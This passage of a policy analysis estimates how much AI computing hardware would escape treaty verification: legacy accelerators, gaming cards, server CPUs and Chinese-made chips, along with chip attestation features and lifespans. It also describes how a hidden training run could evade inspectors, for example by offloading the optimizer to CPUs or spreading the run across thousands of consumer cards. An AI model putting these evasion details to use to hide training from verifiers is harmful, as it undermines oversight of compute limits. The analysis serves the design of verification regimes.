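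Volta and Ampere chips add little to the total. Nvidia sold about a million Ampere chips from 2022 on, but each has less than a third of an H100's speed. The range for Ampere is wide because Epoch AI's older series peaks at about 0.9 million H100e, while adding the newer sales data to the older figures for sales before 2022 gives 0.5 million.

Hopper would be the hardest generation for a verifier to ignore. There are enough Hopper chips for 25 runs like Grok 4's, or nine or ten of the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP runs that Nesov thinks the largest developers carried out in 2026. NVIDIA sold most of them in 2023 and 2024, so some are now old enough for their first owners to consider replacing them. They include about 1.5 million H20s, which NVIDIA slowed down to comply with American export rules. The H20s add just 0.22 million H100e to the total because H100e measures only speed.

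Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had started shipping its next-generation Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Google's TPUs come in two lines, one designed to run finished models at low cost and one with more memory for training. Two thirds of the TPU stock in the table is a single model from the first line, the v6e. The training line (the v5p and v7) accounts for only about 0.5 million H100e. This may have changed during 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, totaling 2 million H100e, and about half as much computing power in the second quarter. Together, those two quarters match everything Google had received in the previous three years.

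Amazon's stock is the most concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that about a million of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were in two data centers, in Indiana and Mississippi, by the end of 2025. About two thirds of AMD's stock is one model, the MI300X. About 44,500 of AMD's other chips are in El Capitan, an American government supercomputer.

### Which chips could attest after a software update?

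A software update alone could turn some of this stock into governed hardware, but only if the chips already have two features. The hardware must refuse to run firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Each chip must also contain a private key for signing its reports, installed at the factory, that the owner cannot read. An update can't add the key later, because an owner who received it as software could copy it to other machines or use it to sign false reports.

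NVIDIA's GPUs have required signed firmware since before Volta, so every NVIDIA generation in the table has some form of the first feature. That feature alone makes tampering harder but doesn't let a remote inspector check the chip. The second feature became generally available with Hopper, the first generation that NVIDIA sold with full support for Confidential Computing. Each H100 has a factory-installed key and can sign a report on its firmware and settings. Blackwell extends Confidential Computing to the links between GPUs, and NVIDIA says Rubin extends it to a whole rack. NVIDIA's attestation tools do not support the V100 or the A100, so governing those chips would probably require an external device or regular visits by inspectors.

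| Chips | Signed firmware | Factory key and signed reports | What a software update could provide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volta, Ampere | yes | not supported by NVIDIA's attestation tools | little that an inspector could check remotely |
| Hopper | yes | yes | identity and firmware reports |
| Blackwell, Rubin | yes | yes, with protected links between GPUs | identity and firmware reports for groups of GPUs |
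| TPU, Trainium | controlled by Google and Amazon | depends on the owner's own server security | reports that the owner itself vouches for |
| AMD MI350 series | yes | AMD advertises hardware attestation | probably identity and firmware reports |

By this estimate, between 12 and 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 already have the hardware for basic attestation, nearly all of it from NVIDIA. A regulator that trusts NVIDIA could therefore use basic attestation on most of the world's AI computing power. Reporting what the chips had computed would require new firmware, which NVIDIA would have to write and the verifier would have to examine.

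The 4 million H100e of TPUs and Trainium chips raise a different difficulty, because the companies a verifier would inspect also design the chips. Google designs the TPU and probably owned all of them until it began selling them to other companies in 2026. Amazon designs Trainium through a subsidiary and runs the chips in its own data centers. Both companies have strong server security. Google's servers contain a chip called Titan that checks firmware at start-up, and Amazon's use their own system, Nitro. But a certificate from Google does little to show that Google isn't hiding a training run, whereas a chip bought from NVIDIA at least comes from a company other than the one under inspection.

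AMD's older chips pose the same problem as Ampere chips, on a smaller scale. The MI350 series, for which AMD advertises hardware attestation, made up only about an eighth of AMD's stock in the table.

### How long will these chips last?

Epoch AI estimates that a data-center AI chip typically lasts three to six years, though it says the exact figure is controversial. Accountants, engineers and renters look at the question differently.

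The easiest server lifespans to find are the ones companies use in their accounting. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers that year from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These periods reflect how long a company expects its servers to be of value to it, rather than how long they will work.

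Failure rates suggest that most chips physically outlive these schedules. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs and 72 caused by faulty GPU memory. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year, and 62% of the chips would still work after five years. Many such faults end with a restart or a repair, so the true loss was probably lower. However, chips may fail more often after years of heavy use, and Meta's figures cover less than two months.

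Most owners retire chips because better chips could use the same electricity. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and a data center needs roughly twice that to run it. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity at full load costs about $560, compared with a purchase price of around $12,000, so an owner with power to spare has good reason to keep the chip running. But one megawatt can run either about 1,250 A100s (about 390 H100e) or about 420 B200s (about 1,050 H100e). An owner with no spare power can therefore get 2.7 times the computing power by replacing A100s with B200s, and can sell the old chips to someone with cheaper or more plentiful electricity.

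Customers still rent older chips. Microsoft's cloud service rented out V100s until September 2025, eight years after NVIDIA introduced them. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2025 that the company's A100s, a 2020 design, were fully booked. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which attributes the tight supply mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of its predecessor, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e of computing power and which xAI filled largely with Hopper chips in 2024. If demand stays this strong, owners will probably keep Hopper chips running towards the long end of the range. If demand collapsed, large data centers would retire them sooner and more of them would reach the second-hand market, where verifiers would find them harder to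 track.

The table shows how much of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would remain if every chip left service exactly three or six years after its sale. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were less than a year old at year's end.

| End of | Remaining with a three-year life (million H100e) | Remaining with a six-year life (million H100e) |
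| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 18 | 20 |
| 2027 | 13 | 20 |
| 2028 | 0 | 20 |
| 2029 | 0 | 18 |
| 2030 | 0 | 13 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0 |

Chips sold during 2026 will last until 2029 on the shorter lifetime assumption and 2032 on the longer one. A rule requiring governance mechanisms on all chips made from January 2027 would therefore leave a large stock of legacy accelerators (those made before that date) in service for most of the following three to six years.

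Some chips in any fleet outlast their expected lifetime, and the example run needs only a small fraction of the existing ones. If 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were still working after the rest had gone, they would provide 200,000 H100e, slightly more than a run the size of Grok 4's requires. A run at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,700 H100s, so one surviving chip in 5,000 would be enough.

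## How much do consumer graphics cards add?

Gamers buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and the faster ones can do the arithmetic of AI training. Drawing a game scene means doing similar calculations for millions of pixels at once, and a chip that does this well can also multiply large matrices. Since 2018 NVIDIA has put circuits made for matrix multiplication into most of its gaming cards, and AMD later did the same. None of these cards has a mechanism that would let an inspector see what it has computed. Nominally, the high-end cards shipped since the start of 2023 add between 0.8 million and 10 million H100e, compared with about 40 million for data-center accelerators.

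### Counting the cards

Dow (2024), in *Shipments of graphics add-in boards increase for third quarter in a row*, counts more than 2.3 billion graphics cards sold between 2000 and the end of 2023. Most of them are too old or have too little memory to matter here. The useful number is how many shipped recently, which Dow's firm, Jon Peddie Research, estimates every quarter for desktop computers.

Manufacturers shipped roughly 146 million desktop graphics cards between January 2023 and September 2026. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, reports 44.8 million for 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. The 9.9% fall from the second quarter implies about 12.5 million for that quarter, and PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) reports 11.8 million for the first. For 2024, Tom's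 Hardware's *More than 251 million GPUs shipped in 2024, according to new research* (2025) reports 18.2 million in the first half and 8.1 million in the third quarter, and Peddie (2025), in *PC AIB shipments follow seasonality, show nominal increase for Q4’24*, reports 8.4 million in the fourth. The growth rates in those two articles imply about 31 million for 2023.

PC Gamer has reservations about the quality of the data and notes that the data count cards shipped, not sold, so some may still be in warehouses. The total also leaves out laptops, whose graphics chips are soldered to the main board.

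The share of high-end cards is harder to estimate. Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, surveys its users' computers every month. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 2.32% of surveyed users had a card with 24 GB of memory and 17.07% had one with 16 GB. A month earlier the shares were 5.40% and 26.35%. The real share of 24 GB cards can't have fallen by more than half in a month, so most of the change must come from who answered the survey. According to The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam. RTX 3060 потеряла лидерство*, taking part is voluntary and the results do not reflect sales. The two months' figures can still serve as low and high estimates.

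### Converting cards to H100e

The table gives the manufacturers' specifications for some leading cards, with the H100 for comparison. Speeds are peak 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (trillion bytes per second) | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.00 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 2025 | 838 | 32 | 1.79 | 0.42 |
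| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 2022 | 661 | 24 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5080 | 2025 | 450 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 2025 | about 390 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| NVIDIA RTX 3090 | 2020 | 285 | 24 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

NVIDIA advertises much higher numbers than these. For the RTX 5090 it gives 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second, but that figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Each choice doubles the number, so the 8-bit speed without skipping is a quarter of the advertised figure.

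The low case counts only 24 GB cards, using their November share. These include the RTX 4090, the RTX 3090 and some slower AMD cards, so each card counts as 0.24 H100e, the average of the two NVIDIA models. The high case uses the October shares, counts every 24 GB card as an RTX 4090, and adds the 16 GB cards at 0.20 H100e each.

| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cards shipped, January 2023 to September 2026 | 146 million | 146 million |
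| Cards with 24 GB | 3.4 million (2.32%) | 7.9 million (5.40%) |
| Capacity of the 24 GB cards | 0.8 million H100e | 2.6 million H100e |
| Cards with 16 GB | not counted | 38.5 million (26.35%) |
| Capacity of the 16 GB cards | not counted | 7.7 million H100e |
| Total | 0.8 million H100e | 10.3 million H100e |

The low case is probably too low. Steam's survey includes laptops and old computers, so high-end models are likely to be more common among recent desktop cards than among the computers surveyed. The low case also leaves out 32 GB cards such as the RTX 5090. The high case is generous in another way, because it includes many slower 16 GB cards. In the November survey, the RTX 5080 and the RX 9070 XT together account for only about 3.3 of the 17 percentage points for 16 GB cards. Many of the rest are slower models, such as the 16 GB version of NVIDIA's RTX 5060 Ti, rated at about 0.10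 H100e. If every 16 GB card were that slow, the high case would fall to about 6.5 million.

That leaves about 100 million cheaper cards in the high case. At 0.07 H100e each, they would add 7 million H100e, but most of them have 12 GB of memory or less. NVIDIA made 89% of the cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and AMD about 9%, according to Centrum.cz's *Grafické karty jsou pro hráče už příliš drahé*, so errors in the estimate for AMD's cards hardly change the total.

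### What separates gaming cards from data-center chips

Gaming cards have much less memory than data-center chips, but not much less relative to their speed. Three RTX 4090s together have about the same peak speed as one H100, 72 GB of memory to its 80 GB, and close to the same combined memory bandwidth. They are harder to use for training because the memory is spread over three times as many chips. The trillion-parameter model that would fill 200 H100s during training would fill 667 RTX 4090s or 1,000 RTX 5080s, all of which would have to keep exchanging results.

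Consumer cards would also exchange data far more slowly. An H100 can trade data with the other chips in its server over NVIDIA's NVLink connection at 900 billion bytes per second, counting both directions. An RTX 4090 has to use the computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries 64 billion. The RTX 5090's slot is twice as fast, but still only a seventh of the H100's speed. NVIDIA last offered NVLink on gaming cards in the RTX 3090's generation, and it connected them only in pairs. Some training methods need less communication, but they have other drawbacks.

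The third difference is legal. NVIDIA's license for its gaming drivers, the software that lets a computer use the card, prohibits data-center use. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in May 2024, lists the loss of support and warranty among the practical problems this causes. A license would hardly deter a state that was already breaking a treaty. But legitimate cloud companies have to respect it, so an inspector who found thousands of gaming cards in a commercial data center would have reason to ask for an explanation.

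IAPS concluded from published research and interviews with specialists in distributed computing that these problems were probably manageable with a lot of engineering work. It estimated that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. An H100's peak speed is also three times an RTX 4090's, so the 2025 estimate allows for little loss from slow links. Nobody has published a frontier-scale training run on gaming cards that would test the estimate.

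### The case for exempting them

A treaty requiring governance mechanisms on AI chips would have to specify whether gaming cards count. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think gaming cards could probably be left out. Their report proposes one such mechanism, a security processor, for data-center chips, and a register of older chips that lack it.

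Aarne and Petrie doubt that enough gaming cards exist for anyone to build a large stockpile, and argue that a buyer would be more obvious the larger the share of the supply it took. They expect intelligence agencies and data-center inspections to quickly catch states and large companies that tried, and suggest that distributors could be asked to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. They also note that large companies already avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons, even though the cards are better value.

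Aarne and Petrie also argue that restricting new cards would burden trade and ordinary buyers but do little to hamper anyone set on misuse, because recalling the cards people already own would be impractical. Small groups could still use gaming cards to run models or to fine-tune them (train an existing model a little further), but Aarne and Petrie think these groups would rarely get hold of a powerful model's weights. That depends on developers keeping the weights secret, and some developers publish theirs.

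As conditions of the exemption, Aarne and Petrie want reasonable efforts to make the cards less useful for large-scale computing and to stop any one actor from stockpiling them. One suggestion is a small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking, which would encourage manufacturers to sell more products, like game consoles, that can't easily run arbitrary software.

### Are there too few cards?

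Aarne and Petrie cite the IAPS study for the claim about numbers, but the study only partly supports it. IAPS simulated Chinese buyers collecting as many high-end gaming cards as they could through 2035. It found that a well-resourced effort could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that by a factor of about three. IAPS judged the most ambitious scenario implausible because imports on that scale would probably provoke tighter controls.

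IAPS concluded that such a stockpile would be too small to keep up with the frontier. It would still be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and twenty times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

The next table applies the test to each threshold, again assuming 90 days, 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization, with three RTX 4090s in place of each H100. The comparisons use the low case, in which manufacturers shipped about 1 million 24 GB cards in 2025 and 3.4 million since the start of 2023.

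| Size of run (FLOP) | RTX 4090s needed | Share of one year's 24 GB cards | Share of those shipped since 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 1,100 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 10^25 | 11,000 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10^26 | 110,000 | 11% | 3% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 560,000 | 54% | 16% |
| 10^27 | 1.1 million | 107% | 33% |
| 1.3 × 10^27 (Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026) | 1.45 million | 139% | 43% |

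The premise holds up fairly well for frontier runs. A developer matching Grok 4 on gaming cards would need more than half of a year's supply of the best ones, and gamers and retailers would notice the shortage. At the October share there would be 2.3 times as many cards, but the developer would still need almost a quarter of the year's supply. Power use would also reveal the cluster. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts and an H100 up to 700, so three of the gaming cards use almost twice as much power as the H100 they replace. Matching Grok 4 would take about 250 megawatts for the cards alone.

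At 35% utilization, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 11,000 consumer graphics cards, about 1% of a year's supply, and a run at the 10^24 limit would need a tenth as many. Real gaming clusters would achieve lower utilization, but even at a fifth of that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,600 cards. If a developer hid only the part of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP run that exceeded a limit of 10^25, it would need about 2,200 cards at 35% utilization.

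Scher and colleagues also propose a limit for post-training, the work that improves a model after pretraining. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban above 10^23 FLOP. About 110 RTX 4090s could perform that much computation in 90 days. The proposal's monitoring threshold is 16 H100s, which have roughly the same peak speed as 48 RTX 4090s. A large gaming café has that many computers, although an ordinary café's network would make them a very poor training cluster. Applying the threshold to gaming cards would cover many people with no interest in AI, but exempting the cards would miss clusters of the size the rule is meant to catch.

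Bulk buying is also less likely to be noticed when it involves fewer cards. If distributors had to document one sale in every thousand, the sample would almost certainly include some of 11,000 cards bought for a hidden cluster, and would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of 1,100. But the record of a first sale doesn't show where a card went afterwards. IAPS cites press reports that Chinese resellers were stockpiling gaming cards and that workshops were refitting them for AI work, for instance with more memory. Journalists apparently noticed this trade only after it was well established.

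The point about recalls is the strongest of the three. Nobody could collect 146 million cards from their owners, and old cards stay in use for a long time. According to The Geek, the GTX 1650, a cheap card from 2019, was still more common in the November survey than the RTX 5080 (2.41% against 1.84%). The difficulty of a recall is a reason not to attempt one, but at low thresholds the cards could still be used to break the limit.

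### Moving frontier or fixed limit

Besides pointing to scarcity, Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement only needs to govern the most capable models of the day, because developers with far more computing power will always have better models and can use them to defend against whatever others build. By this argument, it would matter little if someone trained a 2024-quality model on gaming cards in 2028.

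The argument works for a treaty that lets frontier development continue under inspection, but much less well for a prohibition like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because the large developers would have to stop too. The developers' existing models might still help with defense, but their lead over a cheater would no longer grow.

Koopmanschap and Barten left gaming cards out of their analysis but name them as a problem for later work, because better hardware and training methods that need less communication would let a given run fit on gaming cards and scattered machines. They say the pace of these changes will determine how long today's enforcement measures last.

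Leaving the cards out also affects Koopmanschap and Barten's more optimistic findings. They conclude that regulators could track new chips even under a low threshold, partly because only TSMC does the advanced packaging for frontier accelerators at scale and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory and simpler packaging instead. TSMC makes the processors for NVIDIA's current gaming cards, so a regulator could still count them at the factory, but it would then have to follow tens of millions of cards a year through shops to private homes.

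Market trends may slow the change that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. Peddie (2026) reports in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* that AI data centers are absorbing a growing share of memory production. Card makers may respond by raising prices or by holding the memory on each card steady for longer. Shipments fell in the third quarter of 2026, when they normally rise by about 14%, and Jon Peddie Research forecasts 33.6 million cards for 2028, a quarter fewer than in 2025. Even so, sales of the kind of card that matters here need not fall. Peddie reports in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that high-end sales jumped in spring 2026 even as prices rose, which he attributes to buyers trying to get ahead of further increases.

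Falling sales would make little difference to a low limit, because the cards already sold would remain in circulation. If the threshold of 10^24 FLOP fell threefold a year to keep pace with better algorithms, the number of RTX 4090s needed to reach it would drop from 1,100 to about 120 in two years. Aarne and Petrie accept that even small amounts of computing power might turn out to be a serious threat. In that case, they would rely on intelligence agencies and police, with help from AI, to find the people misusing the cards.

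## What could server CPUs contribute?

Regulators who exempted gaming cards would also have to decide whether to exempt server CPUs. The world's server CPUs have a combined theoretical capacity of between 2.5 and 12 million H100e, about as much as the graphics cards. CPUs are slow at the arithmetic of the backward pass but have plenty of memory for the optimizer step.

### How many there are

*Server stock data* (Hintemann, Hinterholzer and Konrat, 2024) estimates that 63 to 107 million servers were running worldwide in 2024, with about 80 million most likely. The estimate adds up past sales and assumes that each server lasts five to six years. The range is wide mainly because market analysts disagree about sales. Manufacturers sell almost half of all servers directly to large cloud companies, which rarely disclose how many they buy.

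Analysts still disagree about server shipments. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to ship 18.95 million servers in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：2026年第3季全球伺服器出貨季減0.8% 第4季Arm架構新機放量*. Taiwan's Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute (MIC) expects 16.6 million, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In February, DIGITIMES (2026) put 2025 shipments at 15.6 million, but the growth rate in its newer forecast implies 16.6 million. Adding two years of sales to Hintemann and colleagues' middle estimate, and subtracting the servers that reach the end of a five-and-a-half-year life, gives 82 to 86 million servers at the end of 2026.

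Most servers have two CPUs. AMD and Intel shipped 8.13 million data-center CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*, and DIGITIMES's forecast implies that about 4.6 million servers shipped in the same quarter. At that ratio of about 1.75 CPUs per server, the whole stock of servers contains roughly 145 million CPUs.

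### Fast memory, slow arithmetic

A server CPU has dozens of cores, each of which can run its own program. Since about 2017 most of Intel's server cores have had AVX-512, a set of instructions that handle 512 bits of numbers at a time. With the Sapphire Rapids generation, Intel added a unit built for multiplying matrices, called AMX. Each core with AMX can do 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle, so a 56-core chip running at 2.5 billion cycles per second has a peak of

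56 × 1,024 × 2.5 × 10^9 = 143 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

*CoX-MoE* (Son, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same figure, 144 trillion, and lists 18 trillion for the same chip using only AVX-512.

AMD's EPYC chips sold through 2025 have no matrix unit and rely on AVX-512 vector instructions. NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace CPU has no matrix unit either. NVIDIA rates a pair of Graces at 7.1 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Each chip could do at most eight times as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, or about 28 trillion. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) lists Grace's memory bandwidth as 500 billion bytes per second, which is higher than that of Sapphire Rapids.

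The table compares these CPUs with an H100. The figures for Intel's Granite Rapids (2024) and AMD's Turin are calculated from the manufacturers' core counts, clock speeds and memory specifications.

| Processor | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory speed (billion bytes per second) | CPUs to match an H100's arithmetic | CPUs to match an H100's memory speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
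| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 3,350 | – | – |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids, 56 cores, with AMX | 144 | 300 | 7 | 11 |
| The same chip with AVX-512 only | 18 | 300 | 55 | 11 |
| Intel Granite Rapids, 128 cores, with AMX | about 260 | 614 | 4 | 5 |
| AMD EPYC Turin, 128 cores | about 44 | 576 | 22 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Grace, 72 cores | at most 28 | 500 | 35 | 7 |

Real programs run far below AMX's peak speed. *DualPace* (2026), a paper on sharing a chatbot's work between a GPU and a CPU, cites measurements of 20 trillion operations per second on Sapphire Rapids and 40 trillion on Granite Rapids. The Sapphire Rapids figure is 14% of the peak in the table. An H100 at the 35% utilization assumed for the Grok 4 example does 346 trillion, so replacing it would take 17 Sapphire Rapids chips instead of seven. *DualPace* also reports timings for parts of a small language model on a 12-core Intel chip and an RTX 4090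 gaming card. The CPU was nearly a hundred times slower than the card with AVX-512 and about ten times slower with AMX.

Older servers are even slower. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the same software on a new Intel server with AMX and on a rented machine with an Ice Lake CPU, a generation released in 2021. The older chip lacks the kind of 16-bit arithmetic used in training, so the program switched to 32-bit numbers without warning.

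### The total in H100e

Manufacturers probably shipped about 100 million server CPUs between January 2023, when Sapphire Rapids went on sale, and September 2026. Intel made 64.5% of those shipped in the latest quarter and a larger share in earlier years, so about 70 million may be Intel's. Nobody publishes how many of them have AMX or how many cores they have. Intel kept selling older models for some time, and some of its newer chips lack AMX.

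The low case assumes that half of these 70 million chips have AMX and that the average one has 20 cores. The high case treats all of them as 56-core Sapphire Rapids chips. For each of the remaining CPUs, the low case assumes 6 trillion operations per second, about the speed of a large Ice Lake chip in 32-bit arithmetic, and the high case assumes 18 trillion.

| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
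| CPUs with AMX | 35 million | 70 million |
| Their capacity | 1.8 million H100e | 10.2 million H100e |
| Other server CPUs in service | 110 million | 75 million |
| Their capacity | 0.7 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| Total | 2.5 million H100e | 11.6 million H100e |

The high case is far too generous. At the measured speed of Sapphire Rapids, the 70 million AMX chips in that case would do the work of about 4 million H100s at 35% utilization. Even so, the stock is growing. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that shipments will rise about 12% in 2026, and reports that AI agents and other uses of finished models are adding to demand for ordinary servers.

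### The CPUs beside the accelerators

Accelerators need CPUs to load data, start programs and manage the network. NVIDIA's eight-GPU H100 server contains two 56-core Sapphire Rapids CPUs. Together, the CPUs have less than 4% of the eight GPUs' combined peak 16-bit speed, but the server has 2 TB of ordinary memory, compared with 640 GB on the GPUs. In NVIDIA's Blackwell racks, one Grace CPU usually serves two GPUs.

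The share of servers that contain accelerators depends on the definition. MIC forecasts 4.6 million AI servers for 2026, or 28% of the total, while TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) put the share at 17%. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives IDC's figures for server revenue and average price. Dividing revenue by price shows that manufacturers sold about half a million GPU servers and about 4 million servers without accelerators in that quarter.

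If AI servers have as many CPUs each as other servers, roughly a sixth to a quarter of new server CPUs go into servers with accelerators. An inspector visiting a declared AI data center would find these CPUs without looking for them. But a system that monitored only the accelerators would not record what the CPUs did, even though the CPUs have direct access to the accelerators' data.

### Which CPUs can attest?

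Many server CPUs already have attestation, in which the CPU signs a statement about the software that started inside a protected area. It was originally added so that customers could trust a cloud provider with private data. In 2015 Intel introduced SGX, which protects part of a single program. Its newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. TDX first appeared on some Sapphire Rapids chips and became widely available with the next generation, Emerald Rapids. AMD has offered a similar feature, SEV-SNP, since its third-generation EPYC chips in 2021, and NVIDIA advertises one for Vera, the successor to Grace.

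These features work with AMX. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran language models inside both SGX and TDX, and found that using AMX reduced the slowdown that TDX causes. But the signed statement covers only the protected virtual machine, and the owner can run other programs outside it. A CPU with TDX is therefore still ungoverned unless some other rule forces all work into protected machines.

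In *Part II* of their series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that verifiers use the same features. They describe software on the CPUs that manage the accelerators as the most straightforward way for outsiders to check a developer's claims, with CPU attestation to show that the software is running unaltered. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on versions of this idea.

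A verifier would then have to trust the CPU's security. Baker and colleagues say the security weaknesses they find in AI chips also apply to other high-performance chips in the same cluster, "especially CPUs". They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but fixing flaws in the silicon usually requires replacing the chip. The problem also affects GPUs, because NVIDIA's Confidential Computing on an H100 works with a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

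Some CPUs also come from the company being inspected. According to 聯合新聞網, Google is starting to install its own Arm-based CPUs in its TPU servers in large numbers. An inspector who distrusts Google would have no more reason to trust a certificate from one of those CPUs than one from the TPU beside it.

### Which parts of a run could they carry?

The backward pass of the Grok 4 example, which would take 124,000 H100s, would need 2.1 million Sapphire Rapids chips or 1.1 million Granite Rapids chips at the measured speeds. The Sapphire Rapids chips would fill over a million two-CPU servers, about a quarter of the ordinary servers sold worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. The servers would cost about $14 billion at the average price of nearly $13,000 that Stolarski and colleagues report. The CPUs alone would draw about 750 megawatts, compared with 87 megawatts for the H100s. Only the largest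 cloud companies own that many servers, and using them this way would displace many paying customers. The CPUs also probably would not keep up their measured speed while exchanging results over ordinary data-center networks, as these figures assume.

CPUs are a more realistic substitute if the limit on training compute is low. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take about 6,400 Sapphire Rapids chips at the measured speed, or 3,200 servers, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about ten times as many. Many ordinary data centers are large enough for the smaller run. An inspector looking only for accelerators would miss these data centers, but running thousands of CPUs at full load for three months would show up in a business's electricity use.

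CPUs are better suited to generating text, which depends more on memory speed. In *CoX-MoE*, Son and colleagues used a CPU with AMX to help run mixture-of-experts models on a single GPU, and processed 1.7 to 2.4 times as much text as with the best earlier method. CPUs could similarly help generate text for reinforcement learning.

The optimizer step suits CPUs best, and developers have run it on them for years. In 2021 Microsoft researchers published ZeRO-Offload, a method that keeps the optimizer's records in the server's ordinary memory and has the CPU update the weights. They used it to train a 13-billion-parameter model on one GPU and built it into DeepSpeed, their open-source training library. Training a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter would take 1.1 trillion bytes of memory, more than the GPUs in an eight-H100 server have. If the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter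 were moved to the server's 2 trillion bytes of ordinary memory, the rest would fit on the GPUs.

This offloading slows training, because gradients and new weights must travel between the GPUs and the CPUs at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) measured about 52 gibibytes (55 billion bytes) per second from ordinary memory to an H100. At that speed for each of eight GPUs, the transfers for the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 0.6 seconds per step. In 2025 and 2026, DeepSpeed and PyTorch, the most widely used training library, both offered this offloading as a setting. It mainly helps people with few GPUs. Frontier developers need it much less, because the GPUs in a large cluster have plenty of memory for the optimizer's records.

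CPUs could still run the optimizer easily. If a trillion-parameter model were trained on the 186,000 H100s of the Grok 4 example, with ten million tokens in each batch, each training step would take about 0.93 seconds. For every weight, the optimizer would have to read 14 bytes from memory and write 14 back, or 28 trillion bytes in all. Finishing in a tenth of the step would take about 1,000 Sapphire Rapids chips, and the arithmetic would use only a few percent of their capacity in that time. Older CPUs without AMX would therefore do almost as well. The example cluster already contains about 46,500 CPUs, if each eight-GPU server has two.

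If the optimizer ran on the servers' own CPUs, the gradients would pass from GPU to CPU inside each server, where a tap on the network between servers would not capture them. A verifier who identified training by watching for weight updates on the accelerators would miss the run. But the servers would still have to pool their gradients over the network, and the accelerators would still do almost all the arithmetic, so a verifier who measured either the network traffic or the accelerators' computation would still find it.

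## How much could domestic chip programs such as China's add?

China's chip makers will probably produce about 1 million H100e of AI accelerators in 2026, and most of that will come from Huawei. Epoch AI, in a report on Huawei's prospects updated in September 2026, estimates that NVIDIA will ship about 23 million H100e in the same year. If China's chip makers stayed outside an agreement, they would still add ungoverned chips every year.

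### New supply and old stock

Once a rule required mechanisms on new chips, the ungoverned stock would shrink as owners retired old chips, but a producer outside the rule would keep replacing retired chips with new ungoverned ones. If its output stayed constant, the capacity in service would level off at annual output multiplied by chip lifespan. At Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100e, that comes to 2.6 million H100e with a three-year lifespan and 5.3 million with a six-year lifespan. The total would stay at that level as long as production continued, and rise if output rose.

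For the first few years after a cutover date, the old stock, roughly 40 million H100e in September 2026, would be a much larger problem than new chips. But inspectors could register the old chips once and remove them from the list as owners scrapped them. To track new chips, they would need the cooperation of the government that hosts the factories every year.

### Compliant with whose rule?

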